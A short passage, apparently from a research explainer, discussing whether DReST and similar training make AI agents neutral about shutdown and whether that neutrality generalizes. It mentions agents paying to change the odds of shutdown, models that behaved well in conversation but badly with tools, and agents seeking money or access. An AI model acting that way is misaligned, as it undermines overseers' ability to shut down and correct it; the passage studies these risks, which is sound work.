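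Of the four, only DReST has clear results on a form of influence outside its training, which was paying to change the odds of shutdown. But the test closely resembled the training, since both used short written prompts that gave the run lengths and scores as numbers. An agent at work would rarely get such a clear description. A model trained with DReST could be neutral on these prompts but not elsewhere, like the models that behaved well in conversation but badly when using tools.

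Cullen and colleagues expect neutrality about shutdown to generalize better than most trained behaviors, because the rule is simple and trainers can reward it accurately by observing how long a run lasts. They plan to test this by comparing it with other rules. Even if they are right, this neutrality wouldn't make an agent indifferent to money or access, which can raise its reward within a run of any length.
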